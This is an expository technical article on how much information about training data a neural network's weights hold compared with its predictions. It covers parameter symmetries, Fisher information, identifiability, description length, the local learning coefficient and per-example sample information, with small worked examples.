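# What a neural network stores in its weights and what it uses for prediction

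## Weights, functions and two ways of counting information

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them step by step until the function's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights are all that remains of the examples, which is the starting point of *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019). Weight-space information is what the values of the weights reveal about the training data, whether or not it affects any prediction. Function-space information is what the network's outputs on a stated set or distribution of inputs reveal about the training data. These terms come from *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information* (Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues, 2021). The weights can reveal a good deal that the outputs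 do not, and very small networks are enough to show why.

### Many settings of the weights, one function

Take a network with one input x and a hidden layer of two units. Each unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight w, adds a constant c (a bias, which counts among the weights) and passes the result through a fixed curve g. The output is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight v:

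f(x) = v₁·g(w₁x + c₁) + v₂·g(w₂x + c₂)

A common choice for g is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Real networks stack many such layers, often with thousands of units in each.

Swapping the two units along with their weights only reorders the terms of the sum, so the list of weights changes but the function does not. A layer of h units allows h! such orderings. With ReLU, a unit's weights can also be rescaled. Doubling w₁ and c₁ doubles the unit's value, and halving v₁ then restores the original output. Any positive factor works, so every hidden unit adds a continuous line of equivalent settings. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives short proofs of both facts and notes that swapping works for any g, while rescaling fails for S-shaped curves such as tanh. Tanh has a smaller symmetry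 of its own. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the sign of every weight that touches a unit leaves the function unchanged.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects these symmetries for the usual building blocks, including the transformer, the design behind current language models. Each attention head in a transformer compares pieces of text using two matrices, and only their product affects the result. One can therefore multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix and adjust the other so that the product stays the same. The two matrices that carry the head's result onward can be changed in the same way. In a model of width 768 with heads of width 64, 8,192 of the 196,608 numbers in each head are redundant, or about 4 percent.

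### The smallest example

The simplest network with this property is linear and has two weights, f(x) = a·b·x, so its output depends on the weights only through their product. Suppose that a training procedure ends at (a, b) = (2, 3) if a certain example was in the data, and at (6, 1) if it was not. Anyone who knows the procedure can tell from the weights whether the example was there, but not from the outputs, because both settings compute exactly 6x. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the weights hold one bit of information about the example and the outputs hold none.

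Real training can leave such a trace, although the example stipulates its two end points. Gradient descent, the standard method, moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error. With infinitely small steps it would leave no trace here, because it keeps a² − b² constant (one of the conserved quantities that Zhao and colleagues connect with symmetries). From a given start, the final product then fixes a and b up to a common sign. With finite steps, however, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²s², where η is the step size and s is the slope of the error with respect to the product ab. The slope depends on the data, and so does the final place on the curve ab = 6. The example uses (2, 3) and (6, 1) for convenience, since end points that far apart would take very large steps or some other procedure.

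### Putting numbers on it

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, p, is from another, q. It is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The unit is the bit if the logarithm is base 2 and the nat, about 1.44 bits, if it is natural. Mutual information measures how far learning one quantity moves the distribution of another, as the average KL divergence of the distribution after learning from the distribution before.

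In the a·b·x case, someone who does not know whether the example was in the data gives (2, 3) and (6, 1) a probability of ½ each. Learning the answer puts all the probability on one of them. The divergence is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit in either case, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The function 6x has probability 1 both before and after, so its divergence is log₂(1) = 0 bits.

The plain measures stop being useful once the random seed is fixed, because training is then deterministic and the same data always lead to the same weights. Training with an example and training without it each give a distribution that puts all its probability on a single point. The KL divergence between the two distributions is zero if the points coincide and infinite if they differ at all. Mutual information with a yes-or-no fact stays finite, but it is no more useful, since it would be one full bit whether the end points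 were (2, 3) and (2.0000001, 3) or (2, 3) and (6, 1). Achille and colleagues point out that the mutual information between a trained network's input and output is also infinite, because the output is a deterministic function of the input.

The usual fix is smoothing, which adds random noise to the weights, in the analysis only, so that each point becomes a cloud. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width σ, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². The squared distance between (2, 3) and (6, 1) is 16 + 4 = 20, so noise with σ = 1 gives 10 nats. For (2, 3) and (2.0000001, 3), the same noise gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ nats, which seems reasonable for nearly identical weights. Adding noise to the outputs instead gives exactly zero for (2, 3) and (6, 1), because their outputs are the same.

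These numbers depend on the noise (with σ = 10, the 10 nats become 0.1), so a smoothed value means little unless one also states σ. The divergence of 10 nats can far exceed the single bit there was to learn because it measures the average strength of the evidence, in log-odds, that a draw from one cloud did not come from the other, and this evidence can be much stronger than a yes-or-no question requires.

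Equal noise on all weights is also a rather blind choice, because some weights matter to the outputs and others hardly do. The Fisher information matrix, F, keeps track of that. Move the weights by a small step δ, and the output distribution moves, averaged over inputs, by a KL divergence of about ½·δᵀFδ. For a·b·x, with unit noise on the output and inputs whose mean square is 1, the matrix at (2, 3) is

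F = [ 9 6 ; 6 4 ]

The step δ = (2, −3) gives zero because it points along the curve ab = 6. To first order, moving the weights in this direction does not change the outputs. The null space consists of all such directions for a given set of inputs.

The matrix is accurate only for small changes in the weights. For the full move from (2, 3) to (6, 1), δ = (4, −2) and the formula gives 32 nats, but the true value is zero. The formula is wrong here because it approximates a curve with a straight line.

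### From data to weights to outputs

The outputs depend on the training data only through the weights. That makes a chain, data → weights → outputs, and for any such chain there is a theorem, the data-processing inequality: no later link can hold more information about the first link than an earlier one does. Write D for the data, W for the weights and Y for the outputs on some fixed list of inputs. One can split the information that W and Y jointly hold about D in two ways:

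I(D; W) + I(D; Y | W) = I(D; Y) + I(D; W | Y)

The term I(D; Y | W) is the information about D that the outputs add once the weights are known. It is zero, because anyone with the weights can compute the outputs. So I(D; W) is at least as large as I(D; Y), and the difference is I(D; W | Y), the information about D that the weights add once the outputs are known. In the a·b·x example, this difference is the whole bit.

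*Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) uses this chain to bound how much an attacker could recover about data that a network is supposed to have forgotten. It gives one bound for an attacker who holds the weights and a smaller one for an attacker who can only send queries. The bound for the weights involves as many dimensions as the network has weights, while the bound for the outputs grows with the number of queries. Golatkar and colleagues expected a wide gap between the two for a large network and few queries, and their experiments showed one.

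The inequality holds only if the list of inputs does not depend on the data, since otherwise the inputs themselves could reveal information about the data that the outputs do not. It also compares quantities along a single chain, so smoothed values obey it only if the noise enters once, at the weights, and the outputs are computed from the noisy weights. If noise is added to the weights and the outputs separately, the order can reverse. For example, between the weights (2, 3) and (2, 4), weight noise with σ = 1 gives half a nat. At x = 1 the outputs are 6 and 8, and output noise with σ = 0.1 gives 200 nats. The second figure is larger because the outputs were compared at a finer resolution, not because they hold more information than the weights.

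Function-space information depends on which inputs are queried. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and we query only inputs with x₂ = 0, the outputs give no information about w₂, whatever value it took in training. Adding a single query with x₂ = 1 determines w₂ completely. The missing information is not due to a symmetry, because changing w₂ does change the function, but only at inputs where x₂ is nonzero. Larger networks normally have the same limitation. If we observe a thousand single-number outputs from a network with a million weights, there are at least 999,000 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting those outputs, to first order.

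Zhao and colleagues distinguish changes to the weights that preserve the output on every input, on one batch of data, or only on average over a distribution. Networks that differ by a change of the last kind should perform alike on that distribution but may perform differently on others. In the analysis by Golatkar and colleagues, how much a query reveals depends on the difference in outputs relative to how much noise in the weights disturbs the output. Even a small difference can therefore reveal a lot on an input where the noise has little effect, and an attacker can search for such inputs.

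### When the outputs fix the weights

For many kinds of network, knowing the exact outputs on all inputs would leave very little about the weights undetermined. Héctor Sussmann proved this in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the result for networks with a single input unit. A setting of the weights is reducible if some hidden unit has an incoming or outgoing weight of zero, or if two hidden units have the same incoming weight and bias, up to a common sign. A smaller network could then compute the same function. If a setting is not reducible, the only other settings that compute the same function are those obtained by swapping hidden units and flipping signs.

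These symmetries give h units 2ʰ·h! equivalent settings of the weights. The base-2 logarithm of this number is the most information, in bits, that the choice among those settings could hold. It is about 32 bits for 10 units and about 9,500 bits for 1,000 units, whose 3,001 weights take up about 96,000 bits at 32 bits each. But if the random initialization and every training step treat all units alike, the final order of the units is random whatever the data were, so only someone who knows the random seed could hope to learn anything from it.

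In 1993, Fefferman and Markel announced the result for any number of tanh layers in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, and Fefferman (1994) published it in full in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. In principle, observing an unknown network's outputs for arbitrary inputs is enough to work out the number of layers, the number of units in each and all the weights, up to swapping units within a layer and flipping signs. The proof extends the output to complex-valued inputs, where tanh goes to infinity at evenly spaced points, called poles. For a unit in the first layer, the spacing and position of the poles give its weight and bias, up to sign. The poles of each later layer accumulate around those of the layer before, so one can recover the network layer by layer by following where they accumulate.

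The theorem requires that all weights and biases differ from zero, that the biases within a layer differ in absolute value, and that the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit not be a simple fraction (one whose denominator is at most 100 times the square of the next layer's width). Weights picked at random satisfy these conditions with probability one. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, object that the conditions fit practice poorly, since they require every unit to connect to every unit of the next layer and no bias to be zero. Some exclusions are unavoidable. If two units have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so that sum can be split between them in any way. Farrugia-Roberts adds that the probability-zero exceptions may still arise in practice, because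 training does not pick weights at random and may well favour settings with redundant units.

ReLU networks can have redundancies beyond swaps and rescaling, which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) describe in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. A unit may stay at zero for every input, so small changes to its weights don't affect the network's output. Two units in neighbouring layers may also never be active at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect. In their experiments on randomly initialised networks, such hidden symmetries became more likely with depth and less likely as the width and the number of inputs grew together.

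Grillo and Montúfar (2026) give the most general result so far in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. They prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open region of weight settings in which the function determines the weights up to swaps and rescaling. It follows that the functions such a network can compute form a set with as many dimensions as there are weights, minus one for each hidden unit. For example, a network with 2 inputs, 3 hidden units and 1 output has 13 weights and 10 dimensions of functions. If each unit has a thousand incoming weights, rescaling makes only about one weight in a thousand redundant. The result does not extend to all weight settings, and they also construct networks in which no unit can be removed but the weights can still move continuously without changing the function. They note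 that work on classifying the symmetries of transformers has only started.

For tanh networks, these theorems need exact outputs only on an interval, however short, because the networks' functions are analytic and those outputs determine the rest. A ReLU network's function is made of linear pieces, and outputs from one piece determine only that piece. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) gives conditions under which outputs on part of the input space are enough. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) gives conditions under which finitely many inputs are enough to distinguish a setting of the weights from nearby settings, except those that differ only by rescaling.

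The word "exact" is harder to give up. Consider this network with two tanh units:

f(x) = 100·tanh(x + 0.0001) − 100·tanh(x)

The network is not reducible, so by Sussmann's theorem only eight settings of a two-unit network compute this function, all with outgoing weights of plus or minus 100. Yet its output never exceeds 0.01. Rounded to one decimal place, the output is zero everywhere, as it would be with outgoing weights of plus or minus 50 or for a network that always outputs zero. Networks with very different weights can therefore compute nearly equal functions. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a general result of this kind, showing that for practically every activation function in use, some sequences of networks approach the zero function while their weights grow without limit.

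The gap between weights and outputs thus has three causes: symmetries, limited inputs and limited precision. Where the theorems apply, symmetries can account for only a small part of what the weights could store. Limited inputs and limited precision probably matter more in practice, because observers test only a tiny fraction of a large model's possible inputs and read its outputs to finite precision. Testing more inputs and reading outputs more precisely can reduce these two causes, but not the effect of symmetries.

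### Five ways to read a network

A readout is any procedure that extracts information from a trained network. Golatkar and colleagues use the word for any function that an attacker computes from the weights, such as the network's confidence on an input or the time needed to fine-tune it on chosen samples. Five kinds of readout cover the cases in the rest of the field. The network a·b·x is simple enough to try all five on.

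| Readout | What the observer does | Result for (2, 3) and for (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outputs | Asks about inputs of the usual kind | 6x for both |
| Special inputs | Searches for inputs that reveal more | 6x for both, as the symmetry holds for every x |
| Activations | Reads the hidden value b·x | At x = 1: 3 and 1 |
| Further training | Trains a little more and watches the outputs | The product ab moves at relative speeds of 13 and 37 |
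| Weights | Looks at the numbers | (2, 3) and (6, 1) |

Testing a network on ordinary inputs and testing it on special inputs both measure information in function space, and differ only in the distribution of inputs. In the network a·b·x, neither test can recover a and b separately, because the output depends only on their product. In the network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a special input was enough to reveal what ordinary inputs did not. Examining the activations, training the network further or reading the weights directly can reveal more than the outputs do. None of these methods can reveal more about the training data than I(D; W), the information the weights contain about it, because each works from the weights.

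Further training is the exception, because it reveals the difference between the networks through their outputs alone. A small gradient step changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b², which is 4 + 9 = 13 for one network and 36 + 1 = 37 for the other, at (6, 1). If both networks take one step on the same new example, and that example calls for something other than 6x, the network at (6, 1) adapts almost three times as fast. The two networks agreed on every input before that step, but their outputs now differ.

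## Measuring stored information by adding noise to the weights

For the network a·b·x, the smoothed values depended on a noise level that the analyst could choose freely. An older idea is to set the noise level by how much noise can be added before the predictions get worse. If a weight can change a lot without affecting the predictions much, it can be stored as a rough value, which takes few bits. A weight needs many more bits if even a slight change makes the predictions much worse.

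### The cost of sending a weight

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) turned this idea into a calculation. A sender and a receiver both have the inputs of the training examples, but only the sender has the correct outputs. The sender trains a network and transmits its weights, followed by its error on each example. The receiver runs the network on the inputs and corrects for the errors to recover the correct outputs. The minimum description length principle favours the network that makes the whole message shortest, so extra detail in the weights is worth sending only if it saves more bits on the errors than it adds to the weights.

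If the sender rounds all the weights to the same fine grid and codes them with a fixed Gaussian, the number of bits needed for each weight grows with its square. Minimising the total then amounts to weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Hinton and van Camp call using the same precision for every weight "a terrible waste of bits", because some weights need much less. They replace each weight with a Gaussian distribution Q that has its own centre and width. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on another Gaussian, P, and the description length of the noisy weight is KL(Q‖P).

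An argument called "bits back" explains why sending the weights takes so few bits. The sender uses random bits to draw one precise value from Q, then codes that value with P, which takes a long message. Once the receiver has all the correct outputs, it can run the same learning algorithm, arrive at the same Q and work out which random bits the sender used. The message has therefore delivered those bits too, so we subtract them from its length, which leaves KL(Q‖P) on average. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits the first version of the argument to Wallace in 1990.

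If P has centre 0 and width 1, a weight of 1 with noise of width 0.01 takes about 4.6 nats to send. With noise of width 0.5 it takes 0.8 nats, and a weight whose distribution matches P takes none. But wider noise makes the outputs less accurate, so the errors take more nats to send. Training adjusts the centres and widths together to minimize the total for weights and errors.

### A definition for trained networks

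Achille and colleagues build their definition of information in the weights on the same trade-off. First fix a distribution P over the weights, before seeing the data. Then, after seeing the data D, choose a distribution Q and give it the score

C(Q) = (expected loss on D with weights drawn from Q) + β·KL(Q‖P)

The number β sets how much extra loss one accepts to reduce KL(Q‖P) by one nat. The information in the weights at level β is the KL(Q‖P) of the Q with the lowest score for that β, so it is a function of β. At β = 1, the score has the form of Hinton and van Camp's message length. But in a modern network, sending the weights takes far more nats than sending the labels, and Achille and colleagues are interested in how the information changes with β rather than in its absolute size.

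The trained weights are fixed numbers. The distributions P and Q are choices about how to encode them, comparable to a choice of units, and do not describe how training went.

Gaussian choices turn the definition into a formula. Let P have centre 0 and width τ, and let Q have its centre at the trained weights. For a single weight w* at a minimum with curvature h, noise of width σ adds ½hσ² to the expected loss. If τ is much larger than σ, the KL term is log(τ/σ) plus terms that hardly depend on σ. The score is lowest where

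σ² = β/h

so the flatter the loss, the wider the noise. (Achille and colleagues leave out the ½ in their own derivation and get half this variance.) Putting the result back into the KL term gives ½·log(τ²h/β), plus terms that do not depend on the curvature. A weight with a hundred times the curvature of another therefore holds 2.3 nats more.

With k weights, the curvature is a matrix H, the Hessian of the loss. The logarithms for its separate directions add up to the logarithm of its determinant:

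information ≈ ½·log|H| + (k/2)·log(τ²/β) + terms that do not depend on curvature

When a network predicts nearly all its training examples correctly, H is approximately proportional to the Fisher information matrix F. This is why the log-determinant of F measures information.

In a perfectly flat direction, the noise grows until it is as wide as P, and the direction's contribution to the measured information falls to w*²/(2τ²), which is close to zero for large τ. Suppose the network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained only on inputs with x₂ = 0, and someone writes a training example into the digits of w₂. The weight-space information rises by the size of the example, but the Gaussian estimate barely changes. It estimates the information the network uses on its training inputs and is not an upper bound on what the weights reveal. This difference can matter in practice because language models can keep memorised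 text in fairly flat directions.

Another choice of P leads to mutual information. Suppose one knows how likely every possible dataset was, and let Q̄ be the average of Q over all of them. For any P,

average KL(Q‖P) = average KL(Q‖Q̄) + KL(Q̄‖P)

P appears only in the last term, which is zero when P = Q̄, leaving the Shannon mutual information between the dataset and the noisy weights drawn from Q. This is the lowest average value that any P can give for that Q, so a Gaussian P gives an average at least as high. Computing the mutual information requires the distribution of possible datasets, which nobody knows for a real task, whereas the Fisher version requires only one trained network and its data.

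### An experiment with batch sizes

Achille and colleagues compared the two versions on an artificial problem, where one can average over datasets. Each dataset consists of 100 numbers drawn from a Gaussian of width 1 whose mean lies between −1 and 1. The model has one weight, θ, and estimates the mean as φ(θ), where φ is a fixed curve that takes the same value at several values of θ and is steeper near zero. Every dataset therefore has several equally good solutions, and the ones near zero are sharper. They trained the model by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of examples, and varied the batch size.

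With smaller batches, training ended farther from the sharp region, and both the Fisher and the Shannon information fell. Both were highest when each step used all 100 examples. The explanation is that small batches make the steps noisier, and noise moves training out of a sharp valley more easily than out of a flat one. The escape-time formula behind this explanation assumes equal noise in all directions. Noise from real batches is uneven, and for that case the argument relies on later results by others.

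The Shannon version of the information was about 4 nats, while the version using the best Gaussian P was between 4,000 and 5,000. Such a large gap is strange for a model with one weight. By the Gaussian formula, the noise would have to be narrower than the spread of solutions by a factor of roughly e⁴⁰⁰⁰, so the direction of the effect is safer to rely on than the figures.

The size of the KL term matters for guarantees about performance on new inputs. In the PAC-Bayes bound that Achille and colleagues use, with β = 1 and losses between 0 and 1, the expected test loss is at most twice the sum of the training loss and KL/N, where N is the number of examples. For N = 100, 4 nats add 0.08 to the bound. Adding 4,000 nats would raise it by 80, making the bound useless because the loss never exceeds 1.

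They also trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Smaller batches again gave a much lower Fisher information (here the trace of F), and so did training on fewer classes. They could not compute the Shannon information at this scale, so they tested whether the two measures fall together only in the toy model.

### Information that the classifier does not use

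Achille and colleagues use the same noise to measure information in the activations, the values that the hidden units take when the network processes an input. They add Gaussian noise with covariance βF⁻¹ to the weights and recompute the activations. They define the "effective information" at level β as the mutual information between the input and these noisy activations. This measure excludes information about the input that the noise removes from the activations while hardly affecting the predictions.

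For example, suppose the input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A hidden unit has the value u·x, with u = 1, and no connection to the output. The unit holds a perfect copy of x, which is one bit. But changing u can't affect any prediction, so the noise on u can be arbitrarily wide. With very wide noise, u is positive or negative about equally often, so u·x is too, whichever value x has, and the effective information is close to zero.

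The definition addresses why one can often reconstruct the whole image from the last layer of an image classifier, although the task requires only the label. Achille and colleagues write that the extra information may well remain, because nothing forces the network to destroy it, but "the trained classifier has no access to it". They say the same of the weights, which may still hold information about irrelevant features of the input. They also derive that, for small β, lowering the Fisher information of the weights lowers the effective information in the activations. This would explain why a network with little information in its weights ignores irrelevant features.

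"No access" applies only to this network's predictions on inputs of the kind used to compute F. An observer who reads the hidden unit in the example still gets x exactly, and further training that connects the unit to the output would make the network's predictions depend on x.

### The same function, sharp or flat

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that changing a network's weights can change the curvature of the loss without changing the function the network computes. This is a problem for the reasoning above, which treats curvature as a property of what the network has learned. For example, a·b·x equals 6x when (a, b) is (2, 3), (6, 1) or (60, 0.1). With a perfect fit and inputs whose mean square is 1, the curvature summed over all directions is a² + b², the same sum that set the speed of further training. It is 13 at (2, 3), 37 at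 (6, 1) and about 3,600 at (60, 0.1).

ReLU networks allow the same trick through their rescaling symmetry. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum with nonzero curvature has an equivalent whose sharpest direction is arbitrarily sharp. In deep networks, rescaling can sharpen many directions at once. Defining flatness as the volume of the connected region with low loss doesn't help, because that region extends endlessly along the equivalent settings, making every minimum infinitely flat. Dinh and colleagues also point out that, even without any symmetry, describing the weights in other coordinates, such as on a stretched scale, can turn a sharp minimum into a flat one.

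The Gaussian version of information in the weights is open to both objections. For large τ, it assigns (6, 1) about half a nat more than (2, 3), or ½·log(37/13). Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants to measure. Which of the two settings training reached can reveal something about the data, so a measure of weight-space information can reasonably distinguish them. Dinh and colleagues note that KL divergence, unlike flatness, does not depend on the coordinates, so mutual information does not either. A measure of function-space information should give the same value to two settings that compute the same function.

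The evidence linking flatness to good predictions has weakened since then. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes synthetic tasks in which models generalise perfectly at both sharp and flat minima.

### Repairing the curvature

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) answer the objection about coordinates in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*. They point out that curvature always depends on a metric G, which defines the distance between weights. People usually leave G out because they take it to be the identity. If G is converted along with H, the determinant of G⁻¹H is the same in all coordinates. For a single weight, using units ten times smaller divides both H and G by 100, so their ratio doesn't change.

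This leaves open which G to start from. The Fisher matrix F is a poor choice, even though it measures distance by the change in the outputs. Kristiadi and colleagues note that it is singular in networks with more weights than they need, so it is not a valid metric. Even if F were invertible, at a well-fitted minimum F⁻¹H would be close to the identity for every network, because H is close to F there, so it could not distinguish between networks. Kristiadi and colleagues also leave symmetries aside, so their result does not cover the move from (2, 3) to (6, 1) within one set of coordinates.

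One way to deal with symmetries is to treat all equivalent weight settings as a single point and measure curvature in the resulting space, called a quotient. For a·b·x, with a and b kept positive and only rescaling by positive factors counted as a symmetry, the quotient is the line of possible products p = ab. The loss ½(p − 6)² has curvature 1 at p = 6, whichever a and b give that product. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proves that if gradient descent on the quotient is stable at a perfect fit, the flatness measure there (the sum of the curvatures) is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η the step size. Smaller batches therefore force flatter solutions, which agrees with the batch-size experiments. In a test on a ReLU network with ten hidden units, all 11 stable combinations of batch size and step size satisfied the bound.

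The quotient doesn't fully account for ordinary training, which takes its steps in the weights. In a·b·x, the resulting change in p depends on a² + b², which the quotient removes. The quotient also needs its own metric, because curvature depends on the coordinate used. At p = 6, the curvature is 36 when measured in log p instead of p. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) takes the metric from the function itself, for networks with few layers.

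### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose weights the outputs do not determine, avoids the choice of metric by asking how fast the low-loss region shrinks instead of how large it is. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient λ by

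V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε goes to zero

where c is a constant and m a whole number, usually of minor importance. Locating the region takes about λ·log₂(1/ε) bits, so halving a small tolerance costs λ more bits. If the loss is an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is much flatter around zero, λ is only ¼.

In a·b·x, the low-loss region is a strip along the curve ab = 6, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. The strip is narrower at (6, 1) than at (2, 3), but as ε decreases, its width shrinks at the same rate at both points. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of variables affects λ. Rescaling by a fixed factor is such a change, so the objection of Dinh and colleagues does not apply to λ.

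λ doesn't change under rescaling, but it also leaves out the curvature, which is in c. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the volume itself to compare networks from unrelated regions of weight space, but volumes generally change under rescaling. λ also doesn't count data stored in an unused weight. In the network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with x₂ always zero, λ is ½ whatever data w₂ stores.

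To estimate λ, one again adds noise to the weights. A program samples settings near the trained one, favouring those with low loss, and takes

λ ≈ (n/log n)·(average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

for n training examples. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, rescaled a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed constant within its statistical error. They had to adapt the sampler's steps to each rescaling by hand, however, which nobody can do for a network whose scaling is unknown. The estimates also matched the known values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. These networks have the form of a·b·x, with matrices in place of a and b. The known values are for the global coefficient, the smallest of the local ones, so even this comparison is slightly indirect.

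For most nonlinear networks, there is no known exact value to check an estimate against. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), broadly applicable formulas for the local learning coefficient are still largely unknown, even for networks with a single hidden layer. Comparisons of estimates between similar networks are more trustworthy than the absolute values. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, smaller batches and larger step sizes gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss was practically zero in every run.

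### Back to description length

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ with the message of Hinton and van Camp. Their sender first names a distribution from the model and then sends the data coded with it. Distributions that many settings of the weights produce get short names. Compared with a sender who knew the true distribution from the start, the extra length for n examples is

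λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a bounded term

whereas the classical formula has d/2 in place of λ. The theorem assumes independent examples and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly, and neither assumption holds for language models. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also starts from description length but limits the computing power of the observer. Its measure, epiplexity, is the information in the model that gives the shortest description under that limit, whether or not any later task needs it.

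For practical compression, Urdshals and colleagues argue less formally that a network whose loss may rise by ε needs about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. Their argument compares volumes, which gives a loose estimate if all weights get the same precision. For the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with x₂ always zero and ε = 0.0001, the formula gives 3.3 bits per weight, but w₁ needs about 6.6 and w₂ needs none. The average is right only if all the bits can go to w₁.

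Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints, using models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the number of levels at that point with the estimated λ. The relation was close to a straight line over a large range of checkpoints (R² = 0.98), though the fit leaves out some checkpoints. The formula predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of levels, not for the number itself. It also assumes that the tolerated rise in loss approaches zero, and 0.5 is far from that, although other tolerances gave similar results. The main limitations they list are that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values. Rounding doesn't use the sampler, so the agreement is some evidence that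 the estimates track a real property of these models.

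## What one training example adds to the weights and to the predictions

Description length, curvature and the local learning coefficient each give one number for a whole trained network. Harutyunyan and colleagues look at one training example at a time. They ask how much information about it the weights contain and how much of that information the network uses on new inputs. They train once with the example and once without it, then compare the two sets of weights to answer the first question and the two sets of predictions to answer the second.

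### Training with and without the example

Let S be the training set and zᵢ one labelled example in it. The information that the weights hold about zᵢ, given all the other examples, is the KL divergence between the distribution of the weights after training on S and their distribution when a randomly drawn example replaces zᵢ. Computing the second distribution means retraining for a great many replacements, so Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) instead use the distribution after training without zᵢ. On average over the possible examples, the resulting divergence is at least as large as the information. The 2021 paper states this bound for each single example but proves it only for the average, and Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, states it for the average. In a toy regression on 80 points, the information about one point was about 1.3 and the substitute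 about 3.0, so the bound can be fairly loose.

With a fixed random seed, training gives one weight setting w with the example and another, w₋ᵢ, without it. Smoothing turns each into a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance Σ. Write Δ = w − w₋ᵢ for the change in the weights. A draw from the first cloud is w + ξ, where ξ is the noise, and the log of its probability under the first cloud divided by its probability under the second is

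½(ξ + Δ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(ξ + Δ) − ½ξᵀΣ⁻¹ξ = ξᵀΣ⁻¹Δ + ½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ

The KL divergence is the average of this over ξ. Since the noise has mean zero, the first term on the right drops out, which leaves the sample information:

SI = ½(w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(w − w₋ᵢ)

The same calculation works for predictions. Add noise of width σ to the outputs f_w(x) and f_w₋ᵢ(x), take the KL divergence at each new input x, and average over the inputs. The result is the functional sample information:

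F-SI = (average of ‖f_w(x) − f_w₋ᵢ(x)‖²) / (2σ²)

For a small Δ, the average in this formula is approximately ΔᵀFΔ, with F the Fisher information matrix for unit output noise. So

F-SI ≈ ΔᵀFΔ / (2σ²)

which is the formula for sample information with Σ = σ²F⁻¹. In other words, the functional score is approximately a weight score in which each direction gets as much noise as the predictions can tolerate. In the null space of F the noise would have to be infinitely wide, so a change of the weights there adds nothing to the approximate score.

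### A model with two features

The two scores can differ greatly even in a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the weights start at zero and gradient descent minimises the squared error. The first training example is x = (1, 0) with label 1, and fitting it gives w = (1, 0). The second weight stays at zero because the example's second feature is zero. A second example, x = (0, 0.1), also has label 1. Fitting it requires 0.1·w₂ = 1, so training on both examples ends at w = (1, 10).

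The example moves the weights by Δ = (0, 10). With unit noise on each weight, its sample information is ½·10² = 50 nats. Suppose the second feature has a mean square of only 0.0001 in new inputs. The predictions then change by a mean square of 10²·0.0001 = 0.01. With unit noise on the output, the functional sample information is half of that, 0.005 nats. The approximation through F is exact here because the model is linear in its weights.

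A query at (0, 1) gives 0 without the example and 10 with it, so this one output already shows the full 50 nats. (At (0, 10) the outputs differ by 100 and the figure rises to 5,000 nats, because the output noise stays the same while the difference grows.)

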